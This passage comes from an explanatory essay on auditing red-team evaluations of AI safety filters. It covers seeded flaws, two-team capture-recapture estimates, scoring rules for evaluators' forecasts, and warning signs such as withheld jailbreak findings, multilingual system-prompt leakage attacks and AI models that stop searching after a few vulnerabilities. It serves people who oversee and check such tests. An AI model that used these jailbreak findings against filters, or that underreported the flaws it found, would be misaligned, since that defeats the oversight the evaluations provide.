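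The estimate also requires seeded flaws to be as hard to find as real ones. If the evaluators found 40 percent of the seeds but only 20 percent of the real flaws, there are 60 real flaws, not the estimated 30. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), software engineers have used seeding successfully to estimate how many easy errors remain, but not how many hard ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the question of how to ensure that faults planted in a neural network are as hard to find as its real ones. The same problem arises when a filter is built from a neural network, because a planted rule that lets one code through is much tidier than most natural weaknesses.

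*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) shows how much the choice of planted flaws matters. The researchers planted a flaw in each of 24 medical prediction models and had an AI model look for it three times. The AI found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and all three misses were on the same model, where the researchers had reversed the effect of a minor risk factor. A sponsor who plants only large flaws could therefore conclude that its evaluators miss almost nothing.

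Planting flaws may also change how an evaluator searches. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested AI models on programs with different numbers of vulnerabilities. In C programs, one model found 94 percent of the vulnerabilities when each file had one, but only 46 percent when each had nine. The paper describes the models as effectively giving up after a few. An evaluator with the same habit might stop after finding several planted flaws and miss real ones that it would otherwise have found.

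Evaluators who can recognize the seeds have a better way to produce a mild report. They can report all ten seeds and hide half of the real flaws, and the estimate of missing flaws would then be zero. The developer should keep the list of seeds away from anyone who talks to the evaluators and make the seeds resemble flaws found in earlier tests. It also has to remove every seed before launch.

### Estimating missing findings with a second team

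A second team can provide a similar estimate without any seeds, because the first team's findings serve the same purpose. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, of which 6 are the same. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the flaws, its 15 findings imply a total of 50:

total = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The teams found 29 different flaws between them, out of an estimated 50, so about 21 remain. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They catch some frogs, mark and release them, and see how many in the next catch have marks. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested applying it to software vulnerabilities and recommended a small correction, which lowers the estimate here from 50 to 47.

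The method works if the system doesn't change between the tests, the teams work independently, and every flaw is equally easy to find. If the developer repairs the first team's 20 flaws before the second team starts, the teams will have no findings in common and the formula divides by zero. If the second team knows what the first one found and looks elsewhere, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. A bounty that pays only for new findings has the same effect, since it discourages duplicate reports.

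Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. For example, a filter might have 20 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 60 percent chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, for which the chance is 5 percent each. On average, each team would find 16 flaws, and the two teams would have about 7 in common, nearly all easy ones. The formula would then give a total of about 35, though the filter has 100. Briand, El Emam and colleagues studied this kind of estimate for software defects and recommended a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Geer suggested using at least three independent tests, which would give such a model more data but cost another $60,000 here.

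In red-teaming, unlike in biology, somebody must decide whether two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw. If a strict reviewer finds 3 matches between the teams' jailbreaks, the estimate is 100 flaws, but if a lenient reviewer finds 10, the estimate is 30. The developer shouldn't make this decision alone, since it would prefer the lower number.

DevelopSense, a software-testing blog, objects to the whole approach because testers learn as they go and often find problems in clusters. This is true of jailbreaks, where one new trick can quickly expose several flaws. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, also raises doubts about the seeding estimate but argues that a prediction with known weaknesses is better than a guess. A rough result is probably the most useful to a developer. If two capable teams share almost no findings, for example, many flaws probably remain.

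### Telling a poor search from a withheld finding

Neither estimate can show why a flaw is missing from a report. Evaluators who report 4 of 10 seeded flaws may have found only those 4, or they may have found 8 and reported half. The two-team estimate doesn't reveal withholding either. If each team withholds a random half of its findings, the teams report 10 and 7.5 flaws on average, with 1.5 in common, and the formula still gives 50. If both withhold the same embarrassing flaws, the estimate is too low.

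To tell these explanations apart, the developer can check the attempt logs for attempts that should have exposed each seeded flaw missing from the report. If the evaluators never tried anything similar, that suggests a gap in the search. If they tried and got a harmless reply, that suggests bad luck or a lack of skill. If the log contains a clearly dangerous answer that the report leaves out, the omission needs an explanation, but a single case doesn't prove much because the evaluators may have misread the answer.

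The logs should come from the server that ran the model, not from the evaluators' own notes. If the developer might also want to hide a finding, an outside body should keep a copy. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers often can't correct a misleading success rate afterwards without detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing records weren't enough.

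### Paying for an accurate forecast

The developer could also give the evaluators a reason to be candid about flaws they didn't find. It could ask them for the probability that somebody will confirm a serious hole in the filter within a year, and pay them according to the accuracy of their answer. The quadratic scoring rule is one formula for doing this:

payment = $1,000 × [1 − (outcome − forecast)²]

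The outcome is 1 if somebody confirms a hole and 0 otherwise. Suppose an evaluator believes the chance is 70 percent. Reporting 70 percent pays $910 if a hole is confirmed and $510 if not, an average of $790. Reporting 20 percent would pay $360 or $960, an average of $540. Any answer other than 70 percent lowers the average payment by $1,000 times the square of its difference from 70 percent. The evaluator does best by giving an honest forecast, as long as nothing else depends on the forecast.

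An evaluator's forecast usually affects its other income too. In the earlier example of a firm hired one test at a time, a harsh report cost the firm an average of $10,000 in future profit. If forecasting 70 percent instead of 20 has the same effect, honesty gains the firm $250 but costs it $10,000.

Raising the payment has a limited effect. With $40,000 at stake instead of $1,000, the difference in expected payment between the two forecasts grows to $10,000, which matches the lost business. But the firm can also choose a number between 20 and 70 percent, and small distortions barely reduce its payment under the formula. If the expected loss of business rises steadily with the forecast, the firm would do best to say 45 percent. Getting it to forecast within 2.5 points of its real belief would take a stake of $400,000, for a test that cost $60,000. It would be cheaper to stop the developer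 from choosing who gets the next contract.

The rule also needs an outcome that somebody observes later. A hole that nobody looks for counts the same as no hole, so an honest evaluator has to forecast both how weak the filter is and how hard other people will search. If the chance of a hole is 70 percent and others would find it within the year only half the time, the honest forecast is 35 percent. The developer may also replace the filter after three months, before the year is over. It could avoid the wait by asking the evaluators to forecast whether a second team will find a serious hole, though it would then have to pay for that team. It should also make sure the evaluators can't pass a jailbreak to the second team after forecasting that it will find one.

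### Warning signs in the results

A reader can find signs of distortion in a report even if no one has repeated any of the work. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so the signs are best used to decide what to check.

Results that bunch just on the convenient side of a threshold are suspicious, as they were in Gujarat's pollution audits. If six counts as a success, a report with 25 replies scored four, 60 scored five and only 3 scored six deserves a closer look. The bunching may simply be due to grading instructions that describe a five very broadly. Experts can check this by regrading the fives first.

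Severity grades can also cluster just above the threshold for a higher payment. If a bounty pays $2,000 for a medium finding and $10,000 for a high one, a reader can count how many findings only just qualify as high. There may be many because hunters worked hard to reach that level or ignored anything worth less. But if experts who don't know the payment scale grade most of those findings as medium, the money has probably influenced the labels.

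A report with no null results is also odd. Even if evaluators have an 80 percent chance of finding a flaw in any one area, they have only about an 11 percent chance of finding flaws in all ten areas they search. They may have left out the areas where they found nothing, or described the areas after seeing the results. A plan registered before the test would show which areas are missing.

Readers should also check when the testers stopped trying attacks. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) counts only the first successful attack on each model. Most of its successful attacks in another language used French, but the researchers tried French first and tried other languages only on the models they hadn't yet broken, so, as they acknowledge, the counts don't show which language works best. Stopping at one success is reasonable when the aim is to prove that a vulnerability exists,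 but if an automated judge scored the attack, that success may be a false positive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several judged successes for each kind of request instead of stopping at the first.

When evaluators are rewarded if the model passes, reviewers can look for promising attacks that the evaluators dropped. Suppose attempt 212 drew out half of a dangerous answer, and the log shows no further attempts of that kind. The evaluators may have run out of time, but somebody should spend an hour continuing from attempt 212.
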